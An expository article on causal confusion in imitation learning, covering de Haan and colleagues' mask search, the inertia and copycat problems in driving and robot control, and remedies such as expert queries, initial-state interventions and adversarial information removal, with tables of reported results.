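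More recordings wouldn't help this learner, because following the light is the best way to predict the expert's action. The hazard switches in only 5% of steps, while the camera is wrong in 10%. If the hazard switched in 15% of steps, the best predictor would follow the camera. Smooth behavior, poor sensors and a high frame rate therefore all favor following the light. If the engineer recorded the same road at twice the frame rate, the light would match the expert's action about 97% of the time, and the camera would be no more accurate than before.

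The camera works even though it doesn't cause the expert to brake. The expert responds to the hazard and never looks at the learner's camera. If a technician forced the camera to read "hazard" at every step, the expert would still brake half the time, just as she would if he wired the light to stay on. Neither input influences her braking, since $p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{camera}))$ and $p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light}))$ are both 0.5.

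The camera is a proxy for the cause, and it is safe to use because the policy can't change how the reading relates to the hazard. The hazard comes and goes by itself, and the camera errs equally often whoever is driving. The light is related to the hazard only because the driver brakes for it, so a change of driver changes the relation. A real camera is only partly independent of the policy, because a car that brakes late or drifts out of its lane changes its own view of the road.

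### Proposition 1

De Haan and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming that the expert's causes are among the learner's inputs. Their formal argument uses a functional causal model, in which each variable is a function of its parents and a noise term, $Y_i = f_i(\text{parents of } Y_i, E_i)$. They treat any shift in the inputs as an intervention on them. A learner is then robust if it correctly predicts $p(A \mid do(X))$, the expert's response when someone sets all the inputs from outside.

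Proposition 1 concerns what such a learner must have got right. Let $G^*$ be the expert's true graph and $\hat G$ the learner's, both of the form described above, so that they can differ only in which inputs have an arrow to the action. Suppose that the two models agree on every intervention:

$$p_{G^*}(A \mid do(X)) = p_{\hat G}(A \mid do(X)) \quad \text{for all } X \text{ and } A.$$

If the models are also faithful, meaning that every independence in the distribution appears in the graph, then $\hat G = G^*$.

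The proof starts with the intervention, which deletes the arrows from $Z$ to the inputs. The light and the pedestrian then have no common source, so the action can depend on an input $X_i$ only through a direct arrow from $X_i$ to $A$. By faithfulness, every such arrow also produces a dependence, so the action depends on exactly the inputs that have arrows to $A$. Both models give the same distribution under intervention, so they have the same dependences and hence the same arrows.

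The result fails without faithfulness because a learner could draw an arrow from the light to the brake and give it zero weight. It would then predict the expert perfectly but still have the wrong graph.

The proposition supports a narrower claim than the one de Haan and colleagues draw from it informally. It shows that a learner who predicts the expert's response to every possible setting of the inputs must have the right graph. The converse doesn't follow, because a learner with the right arrows may have learned the wrong function along them, braking for pedestrians but too late. Nor does it follow that a policy with the wrong graph will drive badly. The condition covers all settings of the inputs, including many that no rollout would ever produce, so it demands robustness to arbitrary shifts, while a driving policy faces only the shift that its own actions bring about. The camera-only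 policy in the example uses no true cause at all and keeps its 90%. (Critics have gone further and denied that anything in this graph is confounded, given that the learner observes all the causes.)

### Five tasks, with and without the previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested whether the problem arises in practice by adding the clone's previous action to its input on standard control tasks. In MountainCar, a simulated car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gather speed. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot. Pong, Enduro and UpNDown are Atari video games, in which the clone's input is two consecutive frames of the screen. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), recorded it, and trained two clones with identical networks on the same recordings.

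The 2019 experiments compared two conditions. The "Confounded" condition added the previous action to the input variables in MountainCar and Hopper, and displayed it as a small symbol on the screen in the Atari games. The learner was given no indication of where to find it. The "Original" condition replaced the previous action with random noise in MountainCar and Hopper, and left the Atari screens unchanged. The names are a little misleading, because the added input is a nuisance variable and the confounder $Z$ is present in both conditions.

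De Haan and colleagues published numerical Atari rewards only in their May 2019 preprint. They gave the MountainCar and Hopper rewards only as curves. The table combines these rewards with the number of demonstration samples and the range marked on the axis of each held-out loss plot.

| Task | Samples | Held-out loss, marked range | Reward, Original | Reward, Confounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 100 to 5,000 | 0.25 to 1.25 | higher | lower |
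| Hopper | 100 to 300,000 | 0.4 to 1.2 | higher | lower |
| Pong | 10,000 to 800,000 | 0.5 to 1.75 | 15.0 | −4.0 |
| Enduro | 1,000 to 800,000 | 1 to 7 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| UpNDown | 1,000 to 800,000 | 1 to 5 | 80.9 | 24.8 |

Adding the previous action to the input lowered the reward in every task. Pong is the clearest example. Its reward is the clone's points minus its opponent's in a game to 21, and the clone without the previous action won comfortably, while the clone with it lost. Yet the clone with the previous action had the lower loss on held-out demonstrations. The 2018 version reports the same pattern for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. The clone with the previous action predicted the expert better, but its reward never improved, even with 300,000 samples. In Enduro the difference in reward is much smaller, and the preprint's table gives no spread for it.

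De Haan and colleagues state that all the policies reached "near-zero validation error", which seems inconsistent with their plots. A clone that rated MountainCar's three actions as equally likely would have a loss of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, so the upper end of the range marked on the MountainCar plot is no better than guessing. Ordinary overfitting probably hurt both clones somewhat, especially on the smaller datasets. But overfitting can't explain the results on Pong or Walker2d, where the clone that performed worse had the lower held-out loss.

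In some tasks, the clone with the previous action did catch up when trained on many more demonstrations. The hazard example suggests why this can happen in one task and not in another. MountainCar's expert chooses its push from the car's position and speed, and the clone receives both exactly, so with enough samples it can learn that rule and has little to gain from the previous action. In the hazard example, the camera is unreliable, so the light remains useful however many recordings there are. These experiments don't distinguish the causal explanation from a shortage of data, which would also produce a gap that closes as the samples increase.

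The default experiment in the MountainCar code that de Haan and colleagues released is small. It draws 300 training samples and 300 held-out samples from 100,000 recorded steps, and the network has two hidden layers of 50 units. The recordings begin at random positions along the valley and at random speeds, while the test runs use the standard version of the task. No policy caused this mismatch, and both clones face it, so it doesn't explain the difference between them on its own.

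One NeurIPS referee of de Haan and colleagues' paper doubted that real inputs divide into separate factors, as the graph requires. Another asked whether the trouble came mostly from adding previous actions to the input. In these five tasks it did, since adding them was the experiment. The published paper argues in reply that real problems often have no clean "original" input to go back to. A camera image may include the dashboard, and a driver needs some history. Even the Original clone in Pong received two frames, from which it could in principle have inferred its paddle's last movement. It still played well, so how easily a network can extract the previous action may matter, as well as whether the input contains it.

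De Haan and colleagues cited evidence from less artificial inputs. Wang and colleagues' driving policies predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse when their input included past positions. De Haan and colleagues also cited a then-new study of simulated city driving.

### Cars that stop and never restart

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a case of causal confusion in which nobody had deliberately added the misleading input. Their policy received one camera image, a navigation command such as "turn left at the next intersection", and the car's current speed, which a single image doesn't show.

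In the recordings, a car that is standing still, at a red light for example, is almost always still stationary a moment later. Low speed therefore predicts no throttle. A clone that learns this will stop for a good reason but stay stopped after the reason has gone, because it has learned to apply no throttle at zero speed. Codevilla and colleagues named this the inertia problem. The light-following policy in the hazard example gets stuck in the same way if its first action is to brake.

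They recorded an automated expert in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and selected 100 hours of its driving. The expert had access to the exact positions of all cars and pedestrians. They disturbed its steering during a fifth of the recording so that the data included recoveries. They then trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and tested them on a new benchmark, NoCrash. The car must reach a goal within a time limit without a collision on each of 25 routes, in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. A run counted as an inertia failure if the car stood still for at least the last eight seconds before the time limit without any attempt to use the throttle.

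The share of inertia failures rose with the amount of training data. The supplementary results give the causes of failure for 10 and 100 hours, with the largest change in a new town with new weather:

| Task, in a new town with new weather | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty town | 90.67% | 55.33% | 4% | 42% |
| Regular traffic | 56.67% | 42.67% | 6% | 28% |

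The empty town had no other cars or pedestrians to wait for, and collisions became rarer with more data (from 5.33% of runs to 2.67%), so the extra failures were cars that ran out of time. The policy trained on 100 hours had apparently learned to remain stopped without learning very well what to stop for. It crossed 78% of traffic lights on red in these conditions, compared with 64% for the policy trained on 10 hours.

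The effect varied between test conditions. In the new town with familiar weather and no traffic, the extra data cut timeouts from 12.67% to 7.67% and raised the success rate. In the training town it made little difference. Chance also plays a large part in such results. Of two policies that differed only in their random seed, one hit other cars more often and the other tended to stop when nothing threatened it. The percentages in the table are averages over three runs of the benchmark, which don't remove that kind of variation. However, when Codevilla and colleagues trained four policies on each amount of data, without pretraining the vision network on photographs, inertia again became more common as the data grew.

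They attributed the decline to the makeup of the recordings. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviors, so further hours mostly repeat them, and the link between standing still and continuing to stand still strengthens faster than the variety of scenes grows. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) likewise treats inertia as a special case of causal confusion, and adds that inputs such as speed and earlier commands make coverage worse. Each added input splits the training data into more combinations, so the car is more likely to meet one that the recordings hardly contain.

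Speed can be both a cause of the expert's action and a nuisance variable correlated with it through a confounder. The expert in CARLA tried to hold 35 km/h on straight roads, so its throttle presumably depended on its speed. But when it stayed stopped at a red light, it did so because of the light. Masking the speed, as one might mask a dashboard, would remove information the policy needs.

Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input but also trained the network to predict the speed from the image. They wanted the network to depend less on the speed input and more on visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light. In the new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still stopped and never restarted.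 Codevilla and colleagues argued that recorded demonstrations cannot separate spurious correlations from true causes without an explicit causal model or demonstrations gathered while the learner is driving.

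## Finding the true causes by intervention and expert query

A cloning loss does not distinguish causes from correlates, but causal discovery algorithms are meant to do so from the same recordings. De Haan and colleagues tried the standard test on their MountainCar data, and it found no causes. They concluded that the learner has to intervene, by acting or by asking the expert.

### Why recordings may not be enough

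The PC algorithm, probably the most widely used method of causal discovery, tests whether two variables are still correlated given the values of others. An input $X^t_i$ can correlate with the expert's action $A^t$ because it influences the action or because the confounder $Z^t$, the previous state and action, influences both. The algorithm therefore tests whether $X^t_i$ helps to predict $A^t$ when $Z^t$ is already known, and if so, draws an arrow from the input to the action.

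De Haan and colleagues ran this test using mutual information, $I(X; A)$, which measures in bits how much knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$. Two of the inputs, the car's position and speed, cause the expert's action. The third input, the previous action, is the nuisance variable.

| Input | Information about the action | The same, once $Z^t$ is known |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
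| Second cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Nuisance variable | 0.654 | 0.027 |

All three inputs carry information about the action, and the nuisance variable carries nearly as much as the better of the two causes. Conditioning on $Z^t$ removes almost all of this information, so the algorithm would reject all three as causes of the expert's action. The 0.027 bits left for the nuisance variable must be estimation error, because that variable is the previous action, which is already part of $Z^t$ and can't add information. The figures for the two real causes are even smaller.

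The test fails because MountainCar is deterministic. The car's position and speed follow exactly from its previous position, its previous speed and the last push, so $Z^t$ already determines them. This violates faithfulness, because the data contain independences that the graph does not imply. De Haan and colleagues argue that such violations are common in imitation learning. For example, images from a car's camera include the car's unchanging frame, and a robot with a goal has the same goal in its input at every step.

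The hazard example would pass the same test, because its hazard switches at random. The previous action therefore isn't enough to tell whether the hazard has just switched. The camera reading adds about 0.12 bits of information about that, while the light adds none because it only repeats the previous action. Recordings can therefore be enough when the world is unpredictable from one step to the next.

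Demonstrations alone are never enough to identify the true cause when two inputs always occur together. *CIVIL* (2025), a paper on teaching robots from camera images, gives the example of a coffee-making robot whose cup stood next to a bowl in every demonstration. The robot may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl, and no analysis of those demonstrations can rule this out.

### One network for every possible set of causes

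De Haan and colleagues replaced the statistical test with a search. They trained one network to imitate the expert from any subset of the inputs, then used interventions to find the best subset.

A mask $G = (G_1, \dots, G_n)$ is a list of zeros and ones, in which $G_i = 1$ means that the policy may use input $i$. During training, the program draws each $G_i$ at random, multiplies the inputs by the mask, and adjusts the network's parameters $\phi$ to minimize

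$$\mathbb{E}_G\big[\ell\big(f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G]),\, A\big)\big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element and $\ell$ is the usual cloning loss. The network also receives the mask itself, so that it can tell a hidden input from one whose value happens to be zero. After training, it contains a policy $\pi_G$ for each of the $2^n$ masks. Bansal and colleagues' dropout resembles this training, except that their policy always receives every input when it drives.

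In policy-execution mode, the learner finds the best mask by trial:

1. It draws a mask with probability $p(G) \propto \exp\langle w, G\rangle$. The weights $w$ start at zero, so every mask is equally likely at first.
2. It runs $\pi_G$ for one episode and records the return $R_G$, the total reward.
3. It adds the pair $(G, R_G)$ to its results and fits $w$ to all of them by linear regression.
4. It repeats these steps and finally keeps the most probable mask.

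With the linear form, the learner fits one weight per input, plus a constant, instead of estimating a separate score for each of the $2^n$ masks. An input with a high weight is more likely to appear in the next mask.

Expert-query mode requires no reward. The learner runs policies with random masks, collects the states they reach, and computes how much the policies disagree in each state:

$$D(X) = \mathbb{E}_G\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_G(X),\, \pi_{mix}(X)\big)\big].$$

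Here $\pi_{mix}$ is the average of the masked policies, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The expert says what to do in the states where the masked policies disagree most. The learner then fits the weights as before, but favors masks whose policies predict the expert's answers well instead of masks whose policies earn a high return.

In both modes the learner intervenes through its own actions, not by setting the brake light directly. When a masked policy brakes at the wrong time, the light also comes on at the wrong time.

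Images need an extra step because hiding a single pixel does not hide a brake light. De Haan and colleagues used a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Its training favors a disentangled representation, in which each number represents a separate feature of the scene, such as the height of a paddle. They then applied the masks to these numbers, using 30 for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown.

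### The search in the hazard example

The hazard example has two inputs, so there are four masks. Suppose the policy runs for 100 steps after a correct first action, and the reward is the share of those steps on which it does what the expert would do.

| Inputs allowed | What the policy does | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | follows the camera | 0.900 |
| Light only | repeats its first action | 0.545 |
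| Both | repeats its first action | 0.545 |
| Neither | always takes the same action | 0.500 |

If the learner tries all four masks equally often, each fitted weight is the average agreement with that input minus the average without it:

$$w_{\text{camera}} = \frac{0.900 + 0.545}{2} - \frac{0.545 + 0.500}{2} = +0.20,$$

$$w_{\text{light}} = \frac{0.545 + 0.545}{2} - \frac{0.900 + 0.500}{2} = -0.155.$$

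The most probable mask therefore keeps the camera and hides the light, which is the right choice. The search favors inputs that work when the policy drives, so it can keep the camera even if the camera is not a cause.

The linear fit predicts a score of 0.80 for the camera alone, which actually scores 0.90, and it wrongly ranks the light alone below no inputs. The light raises the score by 0.045 when it is the only input but lowers it by 0.355 when the policy also has the camera, and a single weight can only average these two effects. With more inputs, this averaging could lead to choosing the wrong mask.

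One run per mask would not be enough. A policy that always repeats its first action scores well when the hazard happens not to move, so its agreement varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, compared with 3 for the camera-only policy.

In expert-query mode, the useful states are those where the camera and the light disagree. How often the expert sides with the camera in those states depends on what has been controlling the light:

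| What controls the light | How often the light is right | Expert sides with the camera when the two disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The expert, in the demonstrations | 95% | 32% |
| The camera-only policy | 86% | 59% |
| The light-following policy, at step 20 | 56% | 88% |
| A coin toss | 50% | 90% |

Setting the light by coin toss is a true intervention, and under it the expert agrees with the camera-only policy as often as that policy is correct. The learner's own driving is a weaker intervention, but even the camera-only policy changes the light enough to reverse the expert's preference. A few dozen expert answers from these states would probably identify the right mask, whereas more demonstrations would only confirm the 32%.

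### How well the search worked

De Haan and colleagues tested both modes on the five tasks where adding the previous action had lowered the reward. In MountainCar and Hopper, policy execution found the correct mask after tens of episodes and came close to the reward of the clone that never received the previous action.

For comparison, they ran generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a second network to distinguish the policy's rollouts from the expert's demonstrations and trains the policy to produce rollouts that the network can't distinguish. GAIL took about 1,500 episodes to match their result on Hopper. Its rewards did not differ significantly whether or not the policy's input included the previous action, so causal confusion apparently didn't affect it. This would be explained by GAIL learning from its own rollouts throughout training.

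On the Atari games Pong and UpNDown, policy execution matched the clone that was not given the previous action, and on Enduro it improved on the confounded clone. The clones in these comparisons also received the β-VAE's numbers, and that compression by itself lowered the reward somewhat. De Haan and colleagues checked the Pong mask by replacing the numbers it hid with random values and reconstructing the image. Only the symbol for the previous action changed, while the ball and paddles stayed in place.

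Mask search with expert queries closed part of the gap in MountainCar and Hopper. It used far fewer queries than DAgger, which retrains the policy on the expert's labels for states the policy has reached. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach a similar reward in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. This comparison slightly overstates the mask search's advantage, because the search uses the expert's answers only to choose among policies it has already trained, which takes few answers. DAgger learns new behavior from its answers, including how to recover from mistakes.

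Querying the expert did not work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. A policy that often disagrees with the expert in harmless ways can earn more reward than one that rarely disagrees but does so at a critical moment.

### Masks, mixed inputs and risky runs

The search works only if some mask hides the nuisance variable without hiding a cause. To see how much this matters, de Haan and colleagues applied a fixed random rotation to MountainCar's three inputs, making each new input a mixture of position, speed and previous action. The rotation lowered the reward from −137 to −145 after 30 episodes of policy execution, and from −140 to −165 after 20 expert queries. MountainCar deducts a point per step, so the car took 8 more steps to get up the hill in the first case and 25 more in the second.

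Other researchers had less success with the method on images. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports a re-test on 27 Atari games with the previous action displayed on the screen. Scores were scaled so that random play was 0% and a human player was 100%. Without any interaction to find the best mask, the masked policies had a median score of 36.2%, compared with 44.1% for plain cloning. Interaction improved the scores only slightly. The likely reason is that the β-VAE has trouble separating the features of complicated images.

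Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* that the inputs don't need to be disentangled. They added random masks and policy-execution search to the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a robot policy that predicts a long sequence of actions at once. To support their claim, they prove that the expert's action is a well-defined function of its causes even if the inputs influence one another. But the proof doesn't address the problem in the rotation test. If one number encodes both the pedestrian and the brake light, a mask must keep or hide them together, even if the expert's rule is well defined.

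Chen and colleagues used a simulated two-armed robot that passes a red cube from one hand to the other. Six other cubes lay on the table in every demonstration, and they removed these six for the test.

| Policy | Success with the extra cubes | Success without them |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| ACT with the best mask found | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| ACT with a random mask | not reported | 0.48 |
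| ACT trained on scenes with varied extra cubes (best version) | not reported | 0.91 |

The improvement is large, but it is only weak evidence about causal confusion as de Haan and colleagues defined it. The extra cubes never moved or changed color during training, so they could not have correlated with the expert's actions. The experimenters also caused the shift themselves by removing the cubes, whereas de Haan and colleagues were concerned with shifts caused by the policy's own actions. Much of the gain came without any search, since a random mask already doubled the success rate.

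The size of the representation is another difficulty. ACT's image encoder outputs 153,600 numbers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can try every mask on them. Most random masks also hide something the driver needs, because if the expert's action has $k$ causes, only one random mask in $2^k$ keeps all of them. Testing bad masks in a simulator only takes time, but on a road someone would have to let policies that use them drive, and would also need a reward to score them.

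### Intervening only on the starting state

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to choose the mask without running bad policies. The engineer intervenes once per demonstration, by choosing the expert's starting state.

Later in a run, almost all the variables correlate with each other because they depend on earlier steps. At the first step, their only possible common cause is whatever set up the run, which Pfrommer and colleagues represent as a random seed $W$. If the engineer draws the starting state at random, $W$ no longer influences it, so any remaining correlation between the starting state and the first observation must come from the state's effect on that observation.

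The algorithm keeps an observed feature if some variable of the starting state passes two tests:

1. The variable correlates with the feature at the first step.
2. The same variable correlates with one of the expert's actions during the first $H$ steps.

If no variable passes both, the algorithm masks the feature throughout the run. It measures dependence with Hoeffding's D, which can detect relationships of any shape, using one pair of values from each demonstration.

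In the hazard example, the engineer would start each run with the hazard on or off at random and the light on or off independently of it. The engineer would then keep the camera reading as an input, because the hazard correlates with both that reading and the expert's first action, and drop the light, because it does not correlate with the hazard at the first step.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the algorithm is conservative. Given enough demonstrations, and starting states drawn from the whole range of possible ones, it almost surely never masks a feature that influences the expert. They also prove that randomizing the start never loses a correct mask, and that it produces correct masks in some systems where the same tests would otherwise fail. The proofs rest on four assumptions:

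- The causal graph is the same at every time step.
- Any feature that influences the expert depends on the underlying state. (The expert pays no attention to decoration.)
- The expert reacts to a feature within $H$ steps, if at all.
- The probability distributions are smooth, with no sudden jumps.

The new tests also rely on faithfulness, which de Haan and colleagues showed is violated in MountainCar. But they never condition on the past. A position determined exactly by the previous one is still correlated with it, so the tests can detect the connection despite the determinism.

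The algorithm was tested on two simulated tasks with images as input. In CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, a square in the corner of the image changed color with the previous action. In Reacher, which requires touching a target with a two-jointed arm, the position of a red dot showed the two previous torques. The expert supplied 1,000 demonstrations for CartPole and 2,000 for Reacher.

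Over five training runs, the masked policies did much better on both tasks than policies trained by plain behavioral cloning. In CartPole, the algorithm hid only the feature that encoded the square, and the policy performed about as well as one trained with the square painted over by hand. In Reacher, the masked policy still did worse than one trained with the dot painted over, which Pfrommer and colleagues attribute to the β-VAE not fully separating the dot from the arm.

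Both tasks suited the method. There is no previous action at the first step, so the simulator displayed a random one, which made the nuisance feature independent of the starting state. The method also requires the engineer to know the underlying starting state and set it freely. With a real car, covering the full range of starting states would include starting at speed toward a pedestrian. The expert answers no questions during training but must demonstrate from states someone else chose, which amounts to an expert query made in advance.

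### Choosing among the recordings

The recordings may already contain the informative cases, but the learner may see them too seldom. Showing it those cases more often could then help without new interventions or expert queries. In *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and rewards without trying anything itself. They trained several value estimators on the same data and showed them more of the examples on which the estimators disagreed. Another version favored the examples with the largest prediction errors.

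The first test was a small simulated road with a traffic light. A tile in the corner flashed yellow whenever the vehicle ahead was stopped or blocked, and an agent could choose the best action in 98% of the recorded steps just by watching the tile. With ordinary sampling, an agent that saw the tile needed four times as many training steps to learn the traffic rules as one that never saw it, but with active sampling it learned them about as fast.

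In a maze task, 6,000 recorded episodes had the goal in the top right corner and only 200 had it elsewhere. Active sampling halved the training needed but did not improve the final result much. In the racing game Enduro with the previous action displayed, active sampling raised the best reward by about 40%, and it beat ordinary sampling even with 30% of the data removed. Displaying the previous action hurt performance in only a few of the 20 Atari games that Gupta and colleagues tried, and they chose Enduro because it showed the effect consistently.

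Active sampling works when the right rule fits all the data and the rare cases reveal it. On the simulated road, an agent that obeys the traffic light acts correctly in the 2% of steps where the tile is misleading. Active sampling is less suited to the hazard example, where the camera and the light already disagree in 14% of the demonstrations and the expert's action usually matches the light. Showing the learner more of these cases would only teach it to rely on the light. It would need examples in which someone other than the expert was driving.

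### Expert corrections on real robots

Robotics researchers now collect such examples routinely, though usually to correct a policy's mistakes rather than to identify causes. They seldom use DAgger in its original form with a person as the expert. According to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the expert in DAgger was usually another program, because the expert had to relabel every step of the learner's runs.

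In HG-DAgger, a 2019 variant, a person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble. This is safer, but the person can watch only one robot at a time. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) describes a robot that alerts a person when the forces it measures differ from those it predicted, so one person can supervise several robots.

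Takeovers also change the data. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that long stretches of expert control can carry the robot far from the states its policy would reach. In the hazard example, this matters for causal confusion because the light shows the policy's last action only at the first step of a takeover. From the second step on, it shows the expert's last action, so it is right 95% of the time again, and training on the correction makes the learner rely on it. The original DAgger avoids this problem because the policy keeps control while the expert provides labels.

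Some newer methods leave the policy partly in control. *BlenDAgger* (2026) mixes the person's commands with the policy's, in proportions that depend on how similar the two are, how uncertain the policy is and how much the person is intervening. Its policies outperformed HG-DAgger's on all four tasks, by 30 percentage points or more on the two that used real robots. In a user study, it also made data collection faster.

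*RoboPrompt* (2026) requires less human input, only occasional steering hints. On three real tasks (inserting bread, hanging a cup and pushing a ball), successive rounds of corrections raised the success rate, while the number of hints the robot needed fell or stayed about the same. Success rates alone can't show whether the corrections broke a misleading correlation or just showed the robot how to recover. *Physical AI* adds that corrections help only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

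## Stopping the clone from copying past actions, using recordings alone

Trial runs and expert corrections require an available expert and a safe place to run a half-trained policy. Engineers often have only the recordings. Since 2020, several groups have tried to prevent causal confusion by changing how the clone trains on those recordings. Most have focused on one nuisance correlate, the expert's previous action.

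Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named this case the copycat problem. They expected it to arise when two conditions hold:

1. The expert's actions are strongly correlated over time.
2. The policy can easily recover past actions from its observations.

Their example, a car waiting at a red light, is the inertia problem that Codevilla and colleagues had described. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action makes only one mistake in the whole recording, when the light turns green.

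Successive camera frames can reveal the last action, as Muller and colleagues warned in 2005, so the second condition can hold even without a brake light on the dashboard. Withholding the history often doesn't solve this, because the policy may need it to judge speed.

### Testing a clone for copying

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They removed velocities and forces from the input, leaving the joint positions, and gave the clone the current and previous observations. They then trained a small network to predict each action in the clone's rollouts from only the nine actions before it, and did the same with the expert's runs. If the clone copies past actions, its actions should be easier to predict this way than the expert's.

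The clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks. In Hopper, the mean squared prediction error was $8.60 \times 10^{-3}$ for the expert and $1.07 \times 10^{-3}$ for the clone, a ratio of about eight. The ratio was about three in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and nearly forty in Humanoid. The clone tended to earn less of the expert's reward in tasks where the ratio was larger, with 61% in HalfCheetah, 16% in Hopper and 11% in Humanoid. Some failures also looked like copying. In Walker2d, one clone kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell over.

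Six tasks is a small sample, and the tasks differ in many ways besides how much the clone copies past actions. A robot that stands still for some other reason will also produce predictable actions, and an unpredictable policy isn't necessarily a good one. In the hazard example, where the light shows the previous action, always guessing that the driver will repeat her last action is wrong 5% of the time for the expert, never for the light-following policy, and 21% of the time for the camera-only policy. The camera-only policy switches actions more often than the expert because of the camera's random errors.

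### Removing surplus information about the previous action

Wen and colleagues argue that removing all information about the previous action from the policy's input would remove too much. Copying is only a problem when the previous and current actions are highly correlated, and in that case a policy without any information about the previous action can't predict the current one well.

In the hazard example, a policy that can't use anything that carries information about the previous action loses the light, but it also loses the camera reading. That reading matches the expert's previous action 86% of the time, because a hazard that is there now was usually there a moment ago.

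Wen and colleagues therefore remove only the information about the previous action that the current action does not also contain. This rule still removes the light, because the light shows what the expert did before even when the hazard has just switched. It keeps the camera, which responds only to the current hazard. Once we know that the expert is braking now, the camera adds no information about whether she was braking before.

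The method trains three networks together. An encoder $E$ turns the recent observations into a list of numbers $e_t$, called an embedding. A decoder $F$ predicts the expert's current action $a_t$ from the embedding. An adversary $D$ receives the embedding and the true current action, and tries to predict the previous action $a_{t-1}$. The objective is

$$\min_{E,F}\;\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(F(e_t),\, a_t)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(D(\mu_t,\, a_t),\, a_{t-1}\big),$$

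where $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared error and $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the last two terms.

- The first term is the ordinary cloning loss.
- The second is an information bottleneck. The encoder outputs a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$, from which the program draws $e_t$, and the penalty grows as this distribution departs from a standard one. Each bit that the embedding carries therefore has a cost.
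- The third is the adversary's error, with a minus sign. The adversary adjusts itself to reduce this error, while the encoder changes the embedding to increase it.

The adversary $D$ already receives $a_t$, so hiding information that $a_t$ reveals gives the encoder no advantage. Wen and colleagues call $D$ a target-conditioned adversary for this reason. The table gives the average reward per episode over five training runs.

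| Task | Clone, current observation only | Clone, two observations | With adversary and bottleneck | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 2150 | 2240 | 2348 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1250 | 1270 | 1336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1086 | 1120 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 812 (500,000 queries) | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
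| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1296 | 2170 | 2428 |

The second observation helped the plain clone in five of the six tasks, and adding the adversary and bottleneck improved on that clone in all six. Copying can therefore hurt a clone's performance even when the history helps overall. In Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the method performed nearly as well as DAgger without querying the expert. Randomly dropping the earlier observation, as Bansal and colleagues had done with the car's trail, lowered the reward in five tasks and hardly changed it in the sixth.

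The Humanoid results suggest that copying does not explain all of a clone's poor performance. Of all the tasks, Humanoid had the clone whose actions were most predictable relative to the expert's. The method made them about seven times harder to predict, but the reward stayed below 14% of the expert's.

Removing parts of the method confirmed that the adversary needs the current action as an input, at least in some tasks. Without this input, the reward in Hopper fell from 1086 to 322. In Reacher and Walker2d, removing it made no real difference. Even without an adversary, the bottleneck raised Hopper's reward from 293 to 473.

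An engineer who chose between clones by held-out error would have chosen the wrong one. The Hopper clone trained with the target-conditioned adversary and no bottleneck had an error of $9.48 \times 10^{-3}$ on held-out demonstrations, more than ten times the plain clone's $0.89 \times 10^{-3}$, but its reward was more than twice as high.

### Giving more weight to changes of action

The adversary worked on lists of joint positions, but Wen and colleagues reported no significant improvement yet on images. In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) then used a simpler method that kept the policy's inputs unchanged but changed how much each recorded step counts in training.

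They start from a comparison of two policies. One is a copycat that predicts the expert's action from her past actions alone. It errs at changepoints, such as the moment when a light turns green, which make up a fraction $\epsilon_{CP}$ of the recording. The other is the policy that would earn the most reward when driving. It does not match the recordings perfectly either, because the images are hard to interpret or the expert is inconsistent. If the copycat's error is 1 at each changepoint and 0 elsewhere, cloning prefers it whenever

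$$\text{MSE}(\text{best driver}) > \epsilon_{CP},$$

where the left side is the best driver's mean squared error on the demonstrations. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument isn't fully rigorous, since some third policy might both fit better than the copycat and drive well. The hazard example meets this condition, with 10% on the left and 5% on the right.

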